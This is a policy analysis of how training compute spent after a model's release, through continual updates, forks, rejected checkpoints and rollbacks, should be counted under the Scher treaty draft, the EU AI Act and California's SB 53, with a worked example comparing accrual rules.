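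Researchers compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with adapters and a sparse method. For the sparse method, they built a model with a table of a million memory entries in place of part of one layer. Each update changes only the 500 entries that the model uses heavily for the new fact but rarely for ordinary text. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a smaller model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained the model on 60,000 medical exam questions and tested it on general trivia.

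| Method | Lin and colleagues: fall in general-question score | Gupta and colleagues: gain on medical questions | Gupta and colleagues: change on general trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% | +5.4 points | −9.3 points |
| Adapters | 71% | +4.6 points | −6.3 points |
| Sparse updates | 11% | +2.5 points | −0.4 points |

Lin and colleagues found that the sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other methods, but Gupta and colleagues found that it learned less than half as much as full fine-tuning. The results may differ because Lin and colleagues pre-trained their model with the memory table, while Gupta and colleagues added one to a finished model of half a billion parameters. Both teams worked at a tiny scale, and Gupta and colleagues call their study work in progress, but both found that the same method forgets the most.

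This training uses very little compute. At one update per fact, full fine-tuning on 1,000 facts processes about 4.1 million tokens and takes about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP, three-millionths of the lowest limit in the Scher draft. Even so, it destroyed most of the model's score on general questions. The sparse method did the least damage and, by a calculation from its design, also needed the least compute. It took roughly half as much as full fine-tuning because the backward pass can stop at the memory table in the middle of the network.

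Forgetting makes a running total of compute hard to interpret. A provider can use compute to teach a model something, then to run an update that erases it, and then to restore it. The total includes all three amounts, but the model is only roughly as capable as it was after the first.

### Four outcomes for the same compute

The formula 6ND does not account for the content of the tokens. The provider in the running example uses the same FLOP on each day's billion tokens, whether the text is news, maths, one company's code or examples of obeying every request. The training could give the model more current knowledge, broader ability, a narrow skill or changed behaviour, and these carry very different risks.

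Training on one subject sometimes makes a model better at others. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on maths alone, its score rose from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning test and from 29.4% to 35.3% on a coding test. A compute cap is meant to limit gains like these, but they are unreliable. Training on the same maths problems lowered the planning score of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT from 69.3% to 65.0%.

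Some of Qwen's improvement also came from using old methods more reliably. On a 2024 maths competition, its success rate per attempt doubled from about 16% to 33%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%. That is a difference of only two problems out of 30, but an analysis of the model's reasoning also found that the average number of distinct approaches it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Still, 12.7% of the trained model's answers took an approach that was absent from the original model's samples. On a planning puzzle that the original model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

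Training a model in a narrow skill may leave its other abilities unchanged or slightly worse. The kernel-writing adapter only needed to be good at one kernel, so its makers had no reason to care what else it could do. How dangerous a narrow skill is depends on the skill. Spending a few hundred dollars on faster chip software is mostly harmless, but spending the same amount on a problem in weapons design might not be.

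New factual knowledge is usually the least worrying result of training after release. For example, a model that learns last week's election result becomes more useful but hardly more dangerous. The main hazard is that the update can overwrite what the model learned earlier, including its safety training.

A model's behaviour can change without the model becoming more capable. WildGuardTest measures whether a model refuses the requests it should. Qwen's score on it fell from 74.0% to 66.3% during the maths training, although nobody had tried to change its behaviour. Gemma, which had already received ordinary chat training, lost only about one point.

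Cheng and colleagues also trained Qwen a second way, by having it imitate 40,000 worked maths solutions from a larger model. Its refusal score then fell to 24.5%. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because the tests cut answers off at 4,096 tokens and this version of Qwen reasons at length before it answers. The cutoff may also explain why it scored zero on a science test. Even with a generous allowance for the cutoff, the drop is large for the compute used. Imitation took less than 10^20 FLOP, counting every example at its maximum length. Reinforcement learning involved 27 times as many answers and could have taken up to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, but it lowered the refusal score much less.

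Small changes to the data matter too. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 maths problems and trained for the same number of steps, Qwen did better at coding, refusing and the maths competition (46.2% against 33.1%) than it did with the maths problems alone. A regulator counting only FLOP would have recorded nearly the same number for both runs.

So a single update can have several effects, and the provider may be looking at only one of them. The maths run made Qwen better at planning and worse at refusing harmful requests, which together raise the risk of misuse more than either change would alone.

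### Compute that never appears in the count

Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argue that the link between compute and capability has weakened for large-scale training as well. In 2025 they estimated that compute for reasoning training, which set o1-high apart from GPT-4o, was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training. If reasoning training comes to make up most of the total compute, a model could stay well below a limit chosen for pre-training and still exceed the capability that the limit was meant to prevent.

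They also point to compute used by other models. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Rules typically count the student's training and leave out the teacher's, although the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Generating the training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, and a stronger model, GPT-4o, generated much of that text. Reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, also take compute to train and run.

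The imitation experiment with Qwen fits this critique. The student's training took less than 10^20 FLOP because it imitated answers that Qwen3-32B had already been trained to produce. A provider could likewise update a deployed model every week with answers from a larger in-house model, and the deployed model's total training compute would barely increase.

The same writers give the best reply, which is that developers can still plan compute in advance and auditors can check it afterwards, in the same unit for every company. No test of capability has all three advantages. They also expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that use the most compute. The provider of a model that keeps learning can still set a daily token budget and work out the year's total from it, even if it can't know what users will teach the model.

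The reply is convincing for compute as a first filter, but much less so for compute as a cap. Knowing the amount of compute in advance helps only if it indicates how dangerous the result will be, and for small updates it indicates little. Compute is also harder to measure than it sounds. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute, while Khatri and colleagues, citing GPU-hours, put it at 3.75%. Both groups are informed outsiders and the run is well documented, yet their estimates differ by a factor of about five. DeepSeek could settle the matter from its logs.

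### What nobody has measured

Continual-learning benchmarks are one place to look for the missing evidence. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering and disease forecasting. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer exploratory queries it needs. Halfway through, the benchmark renames the tables, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

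To separate learning from existing ability, they run each system twice, with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier questions in its context, captured 25.4% of the available improvement. The same model with a notepad captured 18.2%, and a more elaborate memory system, which cost the most, captured 8.6%.

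None of these systems changed any weights. The benchmark's rules allow weight updates, but Asawa and colleagues tested only context and external memory, as AI Engineer also points out. Their results therefore measure improvement that uses no training compute, and don't show how much weight updates would have added for the FLOP they use. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as managing context.

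Experiments that do change weights are small. The largest in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 billion. Each used between 7 and 8 × 10^20 FLOP, about what the provider in the running example would use in four days. Cursor's model is much larger, but its gains can't be matched to a FLOP count.

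The biggest gap in the evidence is that no published experiment follows a frontier model through years of small updates, recording the FLOP used and repeating the same tests at regular intervals. Such an experiment would need to compare the model with at least two others, an identical one that is never updated and one that receives all the data in a single large run. It would also have to report each ability separately, because an average can hide losses. In an invented example from AI Engineer, a model's average score over three abilities rises from 65% to 76% in one stage of training, while its score on one of them drops from 85% to 70%.

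Without such an experiment, nobody can say whether 10^23 FLOP spread over two years of daily updates adds as much capability as 10^23 FLOP in one run. It might add far less if the data are repetitive and later updates erase earlier ones. It might add more if users keep bringing problems at the edge of what the model can do, since reinforcement learning gets its signal from those problems.

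## What do existing laws and treaty drafts say about compute spent after release?

The Scher treaty draft, the EU AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, all count at least some training done after release. The EU's guidance counts the most, because it adds the compute from everything a company does to its own model to one running total. None of the three has a rule for adding up the training compute of copies that learn separately from different users.

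Only the Scher draft requires training to stop when a developer reaches a limit. Under that draft, whether a product may keep learning at all could depend on vague wording that creates only some paperwork for a European company.

### The Scher draft

Scher and colleagues define a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether it uses gradients or some other method of search or learning. They make no exception for models already in service. An overnight update to a chatbot's weights is therefore a training run, and so is training an adapter for one customer, because the adapter's weights are parameters too. The definition probably also covers the temporary weights that Ouyang and colleagues' system finds by solving an equation, but it does not cover notes or retrieval.

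The draft uses "post-training" in the usual sense, but also includes any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Every update to a deployed model therefore counts as post-training and is subject to the stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues meant this limit for older models, but their definition also covers new ones. Read literally, the draft would allow a company to pre-train a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP but not to post-train it with another 2 × 10^23, even though the total is only half the overall limit.

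The limits apply to a "run", and the draft does not settle what that means for a model that never stops learning. Its wording supports three readings:

- Each update is a run of its own. This is how engineers would normally describe a pipeline that trains, tests and deploys a checkpoint every few hours.
- The whole series is one run. The definition speaks of a "process", and its examples include iterative self-play, in which a model improves over many rounds by competing against itself. If those rounds form a single run, daily updates might as well.
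- All the training a model has ever received counts together. The commentary describes the limits in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which makes the model the unit of counting.

The third reading fits the purpose of the draft best, since a model's abilities depend on all its training, however its developer divides it up. But that reading is based on a comment, while the binding articles refer to runs. The provider of the 32-billion-parameter model would eventually have to stop under the second or third reading, but not under the first.

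Scher and colleagues address splitting in their hardware rules. Owners may keep small groups of AI chips outside monitored sites, but they may not network them into a larger cluster or move them between sites to defeat monitoring. Countries may not break up a large cluster to escape the rules. The articles on training do not similarly ban dividing one long training effort into many short runs. Such a ban would be easy to add, but someone would still have to decide which updates count as part of the same training effort.

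There is no rule for forks either. The closest case is another example in the definition, a large-scale hyperparameter search, in which a developer trains many trial versions of a model to find out which settings work best. The definition treats the search as a single run, which suggests that Scher and colleagues would count many sets of weights together when they serve one purpose. It is much less clear that a thousand forks, each learning from a different customer, share a purpose in this sense.

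The duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance is also difficult to meet when a model learns from its users. The developer has to give the coalition's technical body access to all the training data before the run starts, but the users haven't produced that data yet. The draft does allow some small changes to the training procedure, which the technical body approves in advance and the developer reports if and when it makes them. Cursor's corrections to its reward function might qualify, but a new batch of conversations probably wouldn't, because it changes the data rather than the procedure. The run must also use only techniques from an approved list, so the technical body could permit or exclude continual learning, whatever its FLOP total.

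A counting mistake could have serious consequences. A country that discovers a run above the limits must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. For a deployed model, halting would presumably mean freezing the weights while people kept using it. More seriously, the draft presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims to create superintelligence. A company that had misjudged when its product updates counted as a single run would face the same presumption as a company with a secret project.

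The head of the technical body can immediately lower the FLOP limits for thirty days if delay would be a security risk. The head cannot use this emergency power to change the definition of a run, so closing the gap would require the ordinary procedure, in which the United States and China each hold a veto.

### The European Union's single lifecycle

The AI Act bases its presumption of systemic risk on the "cumulative" compute used to train a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Compute accumulates for as long as an updated model counts as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run and including all later development by its provider (the company that puts the model on the market under its own name), "whether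 before or after the model has been placed on the market".

The Commission explains this breadth by noting that developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. As a result, the provider of a model that keeps learning can't restart the count by releasing a new version. Announcing a new pre-training run that begins from the old weights doesn't restart it either, because the compute behind those weights carries over.

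The same rule applies when a provider merges the weights of several forks, so the merged model's total includes the compute used to train each one. The guidelines don't specify whether to count the forks' shared pre-training once or once per fork. They also have no rule for forks that stay separate.

Counting continues while the model is in use. A provider that expects its model to stay below 10^25 FLOP should still track compute throughout the model's lifecycle, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. A provider that trains its model with a fixed amount of compute each day could work out years ahead when it will reach the threshold, so its duty to notify might begin long before then.

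Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as including activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release therefore doesn't count. The European Commission's guidelines quote the recital but tell providers to include all compute that contributes or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission's reading seems stronger, because the recital lists things that the total includes without stating that the list is complete. Also, a company that deploys a new checkpoint every few hours has trained each checkpoint before deploying it. But the guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

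The guidelines also count some computation that doesn't update the weights. When a provider trains on synthetic data that isn't public, the total for systemic risk includes the forward passes that generated the data, even for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

This could matter a great deal for a model that learns from its own conversations. Its answers to users are machine-generated text that the public can't see, so the compute spent on them might count once the provider starts selecting some of them for training. If the provider kept, say, one token in a hundred, generating the hundred tokens would take 200N operations and training on the one it kept would take 6N, where N is the number of active parameters. The total would be about 34 times the compute for training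 alone. The Commission probably had purpose-made training data in mind, but the guidelines contain no exception for text that a model first produced for a customer.

The total excludes other computation, including evaluations and the training of reward models and of teacher models for distillation. In the "dreaming" phase that Behrouz and colleagues designed, generating the synthetic texts would count, including the rejected ones, but training throwaway instances only to produce a reward probably would not.

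### When another company does the training

The European Commission calls a company that changes someone else's model a downstream modifier. The company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model. A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

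The test is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. A modifier would therefore reach a fixed threshold more easily with a large model than with a small one.

The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its published answers to common questions. Cursor looks like an exception, because its own training took 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, between five and six times as much as the original model's training. If Cursor offers the model in the EU, that training alone puts it well past the one-third threshold, without counting any of its daily updates.

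Most modifiers do far less training. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, says the guidelines leave open whether a modifier's changes over time add up towards the third. It advises modifiers to keep a running total anyway, given the Act's emphasis on cumulative compute and the whole lifecycle. The guidelines do count compute cumulatively when a company updates its own model.

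Orrick infers that if a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, responsibility for the changed model generally stays with the original provider. That provider may not know about the change, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the provider. Orrick suggests that providers write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts.

It can also be unclear who the modifier is, because many customers train adapters through an online service while the original provider keeps the weights on its own computers. The Commission decides such cases individually and notes that control over the weights may be an important factor. If that control makes the provider the modifier, every customer's adapter could be part of the further development of one model. The guidelines don't specify whether the provider would then add up the compute used for all the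 adapters.

None of this appears to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that July through the Digital Omnibus, but none of the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, concerns how training compute is counted. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another. This is probably a mistake, since the guidelines are dated 18 July 2025 and the threshold the firm quotes matches that version. The Commission has reserved the right to revise or withdraw the guidelines as the technology develops.

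The EU can now punish violations. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

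The act sets no end date for "subsequent", so training after release counts. The phrase "other material modifications" is harder to interpret. It could mean that all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count, and only other kinds of change have to be material. Or "other" could imply that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, in which case a trivial round of fine-tuning would not count. The act does not define "material", so on the second reading a developer could argue that none of its daily updates is material, even if a year of them transforms the model. The first reading is more natural and much easier to apply, because the developer adds up everything.

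The words "a preceding foundation model" suggest that each modified model's total includes the total of the model before it. A fork's total would then include the compute of the common ancestor and the fork's own later training, but not the training of other forks. This treatment of forks is inferred from the grammar, since the legislature did not mention copies. It also did not provide for merges, where a model has several predecessors.

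A company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model probably does not become a frontier developer. The model's total includes the original run, but the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and the fine-tuner has used very little. A company that continually trains its own model might be a frontier developer from the start if it has a firm plan to pass 10^26 operations through years of updates, because the definition includes intended use.

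California has separate rules for counting an update and reporting it. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The act leaves these large developers to decide which modifications are substantial and to describe how they decide in a published safety framework. If a company compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, it may never find a substantial change, however far the model drifts from the version in its last report. Comparing each checkpoint with the last reported version would reveal this drift, but the act doesn't require it.

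The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are harder to meet when a model keeps learning, so the annual review would be a good time to clarify the wording.

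New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it closer to California's. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 therefore may not reflect how New York treats later training.

### Duties and prohibitions

In the EU, a provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP may argue that the model does not match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply while the European Commission considers the argument, and end if it agrees. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A model that crosses the threshold after ten years of small updates would be compared with the best models of that later date, so its provider might well succeed.

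California has no such procedure for individual models, but the duties it imposes are mainly to publish, assess and report. The exceptions in the Scher draft could in principle include routine updates. Without one, a developer that reaches the limit has no way to show that its last few thousand updates taught the model nothing dangerous.

| Rule | Whose training counts | From when | Until when | Copies that learn separately | Result of crossing the line |
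|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher draft | Anyone's | The start of a run | The end of the run; no rule for when successive updates form one run | No rule; no rule for merges | Prohibition |
| EU, original provider | The provider's, and that of anyone acting for it | The large pre-training run | The end of the model's lifecycle, including its time in use | No rule, but a merged model includes the compute of its parts | Notification and safety duties, with a right to contest them |
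| EU, downstream modifier | The modifier's, measured against the original model | The start of the modification | No rule for whether successive modifications add up | No rule | The modifier takes on a provider's duties |
| California, SB 53 | The developer's, plus the original run | The original training run | No end date; "material" has no definition | No rule; no rule for merges | Duties to publish, assess and report |

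## When should an update be added to the count?

An accrual rule determines when an update's compute is added and to which total. A provider that trains its model every five hours could reach the Scher draft's post-training limit in five weeks under one rule and never reach it under another, even if its training is the same. No existing law or draft contains a complete accrual rule.

To compare the possible rules, take one provider and keep its training fixed. Its model is older than the agreement, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has 32 billion active parameters. Every five hours, the provider trains all the weights on 3 billion tokens from user sessions, with a single pass over each token. All these figures are assumptions, though the process is modelled on Cursor's. One cycle takes

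6 × (32 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^9) ≈ 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP.

There are 1,752 such cycles in a year. Together they take about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original training compute.

Because the model predates the agreement, its post-training may use up to 10^23 FLOP, and the provider must report any run above 10^22 FLOP. Day 1 is the day the agreement takes effect. The total excludes the original 3 × 10^24 FLOP because they alone would exceed the limit for all training, even before the first update.

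| Accrual rule | Passes 10^22 FLOP (reporting) | Passes 10^23 FLOP (ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Close the count at release | Never | Never |
| Treat each cycle as its own run | Never | Never |
| Keep a lifetime total | Day 4 | Day 37 |
| Add up the last 30 days | Day 4 | Never |
| Add up the last 12 months | Day 4 | Day 37 |
| Count updates once they exceed 15% of the original compute | Day 163 | Day 163 |
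| Count updates once they exceed a third of the original compute | Day 362 | Day 362 |

### Closing the count at release

The simplest rule is to stop counting on the day the developer releases the model, after which the provider has no more accounting to do. Heim and Koessler argued for something close to this in 2024. They pointed out that measuring the same model repeatedly is difficult, and that fine-tuning compute was small compared with pre-training compute, so leaving it out would hardly change the total. They noted an exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training.

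The model in the worked case would become another exception. In just under three years, its updates would use as much compute as its original training, and none of the updates' compute would count.

Closing the count at release also rewards developers for releasing early. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could take a model below a threshold and train it further on general-purpose data instead of training a larger one from scratch. The original training and the extra training would each stay below the threshold, but their sum would exceed it. If a cap counted only training before release, a developer could release a half-finished model at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and finish training it while it is in use.

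The rule works for models whose weights never change after release, which is still most of them. A regulator could keep it for those models and revise the total whenever a provider changes the weights. The regulator would then need another rule for adding up the compute used for those changes.

### Treating each cycle as its own run

Calling each five-hour cycle a training run is natural, and providers have good engineering reasons to keep cycles short. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on data from older versions of the model is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Small, frequent runs are therefore not a sign that a provider is trying to evade a limit.

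But this rule makes the size of a run depend on the provider's schedule. One cycle uses about a seventeenth of the compute that would require a report. If the provider saved up the same tokens and trained every four days, each run would use 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. If it trained once a quarter, each run would use about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP and be illegal, even though inspectors would find it much easier to examine four versions a year than 1,752.

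The provider could also train far more than it does now. If it trained on 52 billion tokens in each cycle, it would stay just under the reporting limit every time but use about 1.75 × 10^25 FLOP a year, nearly six times the compute of the original training.

Scher and colleagues ban splitting for clusters of chips, and the same fix could be applied to training runs. Two updates would then belong to the same run if the second started from the weights that the first produced. Every update to a continually trained model starts that way, so the count would become a lifetime total.

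A milder fix would count a run as finished once the provider had stopped training for a set period. If that period were 90 days (an assumed figure), the provider could train for 36 days, freeze the weights for 90 and start again with a new allowance. The provider would then use an average of about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP a year, less than a third of what it uses now.

### Keeping a lifetime total

A lifetime total includes every update since the agreement took effect. The provider can't reduce it by changing its schedule, and calculating it takes only a running sum. The EU's guidelines also use a lifetime total for a provider's own model, but they include the original training. Under those guidelines, the provider in the worked case would reach 10^25 FLOP near the end of the seventh year and would then have to notify the Commission. Under the Scher draft, it would have to stop on day 37.

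In practice, the draft would affect the provider even earlier, because it requires an estimate of a run's total FLOP before the run starts. If all the updates form one run, a provider that plans to train indefinitely can't give an estimate below 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors could approve the first update only if the provider promised to stop after 173 cycles, or about 36 days.

Providers that train more slowly would eventually have to stop too. A provider using a tenth as much compute would reach 10^23 FLOP in about a year, and one using a hundredth as much would reach it in about ten years. By then, later updates might have overwritten much of what the early ones taught the model, but the total would still include the compute used for both.

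One way to keep slow-learning models from exceeding the limit is to renew the allowance after an evaluation. Whenever the provider used up its 10^23 FLOP, inspectors would test the current checkpoint and, if they found nothing dangerous, reset the total to zero. The provider in the worked case would need about ten approvals a year and would use ten times the post-training limit, so the tests would be the real restriction. This is a reasonable way to regulate a product that keeps learning, but it only works if the tests can find dangerous capabilities in time.

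### Using a rolling window

A rolling window counts only the compute used in a recent period, such as the last 30 days. Older compute drops out of the total. This turns a limit on a total into a limit on a rate:

highest sustained rate = limit ÷ length of the window

With a limit of 10^23 FLOP and a 30-day window, a provider may use up to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP a day indefinitely. The provider in the worked case uses about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP a day. Its 30-day total levels off at about 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the limit, so the provider never has to stop.

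With a 12-month window, the permitted rate falls to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, about a tenth of what the provider uses, and the provider passes the limit on day 37. Its current rate is legal only if the window is no longer than about 36 days, so it could keep training at that rate under a monthly window but not under a quarterly one.

A window suits modest, steady learning because a provider that reaches the limit can eventually train again. Under the 12-month window, the provider could train for about 36 days, then freeze the weights until its oldest updates were a year old and dropped out of the total. It could also train continuously at a tenth of that rate.

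A short window does not limit the total compute that builds up over the years. Under the 30-day window, a provider could use about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP every year, twelve times the post-training limit. Lowering the limit in proportion to the window would fix this, but holding a provider to 10^23 FLOP a year would require a 30-day limit of about 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than the Scher draft allows without a report. A better fix would be to combine a monthly limit, to catch sudden bursts, with a limit over a much longer period, to catch slow accumulation.

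The window also has to move forward continuously. If the regulator used calendar months instead, a provider could use 10^23 FLOP in the last week of January and another 10^23 FLOP in the first week of February without the two being counted together.

A fixed period can also reduce paperwork without affecting the total. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for leading AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends that, when several variants of one model each exceed a threshold, the developer report only the best variant in each period of, for example, six months. The provider in the worked case produces about 876 checkpoints in six months, so some limit of this kind seems unavoidable, and a regulator could combine it with any of the accrual rules. But the developer decides which variant is best, and the checkpoint that is best at programming may not be the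 most dangerous.

### Counting only a material share

A regulator could also ignore updates until they add up to a set fraction of the model's original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or in total, because they calculated that this is roughly the smallest increase that measurably improves a model's general performance. The EU sets the threshold at one third for companies that modify someone else's model.

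A rule like this spares the many firms and researchers who make small changes to large models. It also lets providers calculate well in advance when they will reach the fraction.

For the cap in the Scher draft, though, both fractions are far too large. If a model took more than 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 15% of that exceeds the post-training limit, so the 15% rule would suspend the limit for the large older models that the limit was written for. In the worked case, the updates begin to count on day 163, when they already total 4.5 times the limit. If only the compute above 15% counted, the provider could keep updating the model until day 199 before reaching the limit.

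The same problem arises with a 20% allowance that Erben and colleagues suggest for the EU. They would let providers leave techniques out of detailed tracking if these together use less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They reason that estimates of the total are uncertain by about that much anyway. The allowance is sensible for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where they are concerned with differences of a factor of ten. The updates in the worked case would stay within the allowance until day 272, when they would have used 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

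The fraction also needs a fixed baseline. If the provider could compare each checkpoint with the one before it, every update would add about 0.02% and none would ever count.

A small fixed exemption would protect minor modifications just as well, and it would not grow with the size of the original model. The Scher draft already exempts runs below 10^22 FLOP from reporting. A regulator would only have to make clear that updates to the same model count cumulatively towards that threshold.

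### The moment of entry

Lifetime totals and totals over a time window both need a definite moment for counting each update. It could be when the gradient is computed, when the provider deploys the new checkpoint, or when a temporary weight change becomes permanent.

In the worked case, only a few hours pass between computing the gradient and deploying the update, so counting at one point or the other changes the total by at most one cycle, or about 0.6% of the post-training limit. The timing matters much more when a developer trains for months before deploying anything. If compute counted only at deployment, the developer could complete a forbidden training run and use the model inside the company while its official total stayed at zero. The Scher draft bans the training itself, so ordinary training has to count as soon as the chips perform it.

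This rule is too broad when a model uses test-time training. Suppose the provider's model also adjusts some of its weights while reading each document and then discards the changes, as in the system of Tandon and colleagues. The backward pass adds at most N operations per token, where N is the number of active parameters. If users send 100 billion tokens a day (an assumed figure), this adds up to 3.2 × 10^21 FLOP a day, more than all the provider's regular training. At that maximum rate, test-time training alone would pass 10^23 FLOP on day 32, even though the model would have kept none of the changes.

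Counting a temporary change only when it becomes permanent would avoid this. The difficulty is that the provider might decide to save the changed weights long after calculating them, and by then it may have no record of the compute. A provisional entry would solve the problem:

1. The provider records the compute when the system calculates the change.
2. It cancels the entry if it deletes the changed weights at the end of the session and uses nothing they produced for training.
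3. The entry becomes final if the provider keeps the weights for later sessions or trains other weights on their output.

In Behrouz and colleagues' sleep procedure, the third step would apply when the system transfers what the fast-changing weights have learned to the slower ones. In the worked example, the updates made every five hours would be final from the start because the provider intends to keep them.

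### Rejected checkpoints and rollbacks

Cursor deploys only the checkpoints that pass its tests, so some training may produce weights that no user ever encounters. Suppose one checkpoint in ten fails in the worked case. Training the failed checkpoints would take about 10^23 FLOP a year, as much as the whole post-training limit. Because that compute is spread evenly over the year, leaving it out would only delay the provider from passing the limit on day 37 to passing it on day 41.

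The Frontier Model Forum would leave out the compute used for discarded versions, on the grounds that the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare work on discarded versions to general research that benefits the whole field. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the compute a project uses, partly to leave developers less room to manipulate the total.

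A provider could easily game a rule that counts only the checkpoints it serves. In each cycle, it could train ten candidate checkpoints from the same starting weights, each with slightly different settings, and serve the best one. It would use 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP and report a tenth of that. The nine rejected candidates would still have helped improve the product, because the provider could identify the best checkpoint only by comparing it with the others. The European Commission counts discarded samples of synthetic data for the same reason, but it does not count failed experiments if their only benefit is what people learn from them.

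*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a stricter test, which would count every computation for which a different result could have changed the model's output. It would presume this connection unless there is a clear reason to rule it out. The nine rejected candidates count, since a better score for any of them could have changed which weights the provider served. A single failed checkpoint also counts, because the provider would have deployed it if it had passed.

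It makes sense for a cap to count rejected checkpoints by default. At the assumed failure rate, an honest provider loses about four days of training. Counting them also prevents a provider with ten candidates per cycle from hiding nine-tenths of its compute.

Rollbacks are harder, because the rejected weights have already been in service. Suppose at the end of day 30 the provider discovers that recent updates have made the model more willing to help with dangerous requests, and restores the checkpoint from the end of day 20. The model's training total was 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP on day 20 and is now 8.3 × 10^22. The restored weights are identical to those of day 20, so there is a good case for returning to the lower figure. The total would then pass the limit on day 47 instead of day 37.

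Keeping the higher figure would give the provider a reason not to roll back. The provider would lose ten days of learning, but the compute used for it would still count, so the provider might try to patch the faulty model instead. A safety rule should not discourage providers from withdrawing a dangerous model.

However, a provider could abuse a total that falls after every rollback by restoring the original weights every 36 days and training them again on the best sessions collected so far. No version would exceed 10^23 FLOP, although the provider would use ten times that amount every year. Each version would also benefit from the discarded ones, because they produced the answers in those sessions and users showed which answers they liked.

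A workable compromise would be to lower the total only if the provider stops training on outputs and rewards that it recorded between the restored checkpoint and the rollback. The provider could still fix the fault that caused the rollback, but it couldn't use those ten days of learning in the next version without counting the compute that produced it.

### When a user's session becomes training data

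The model has already processed the 3 billion tokens in each cycle once, as ordinary inference while serving users. This took 2N operations per token, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per cycle. Training on the same tokens takes another 6N operations per token. If the regulator counts both, the total is a third higher than for training alone.

This would make the provider in the worked case pass 10^23 FLOP on day 28 instead of day 37. It would also raise the provider's 30-day total to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so a provider that could previously train indefinitely under the 30-day window would have to slow down or stop.

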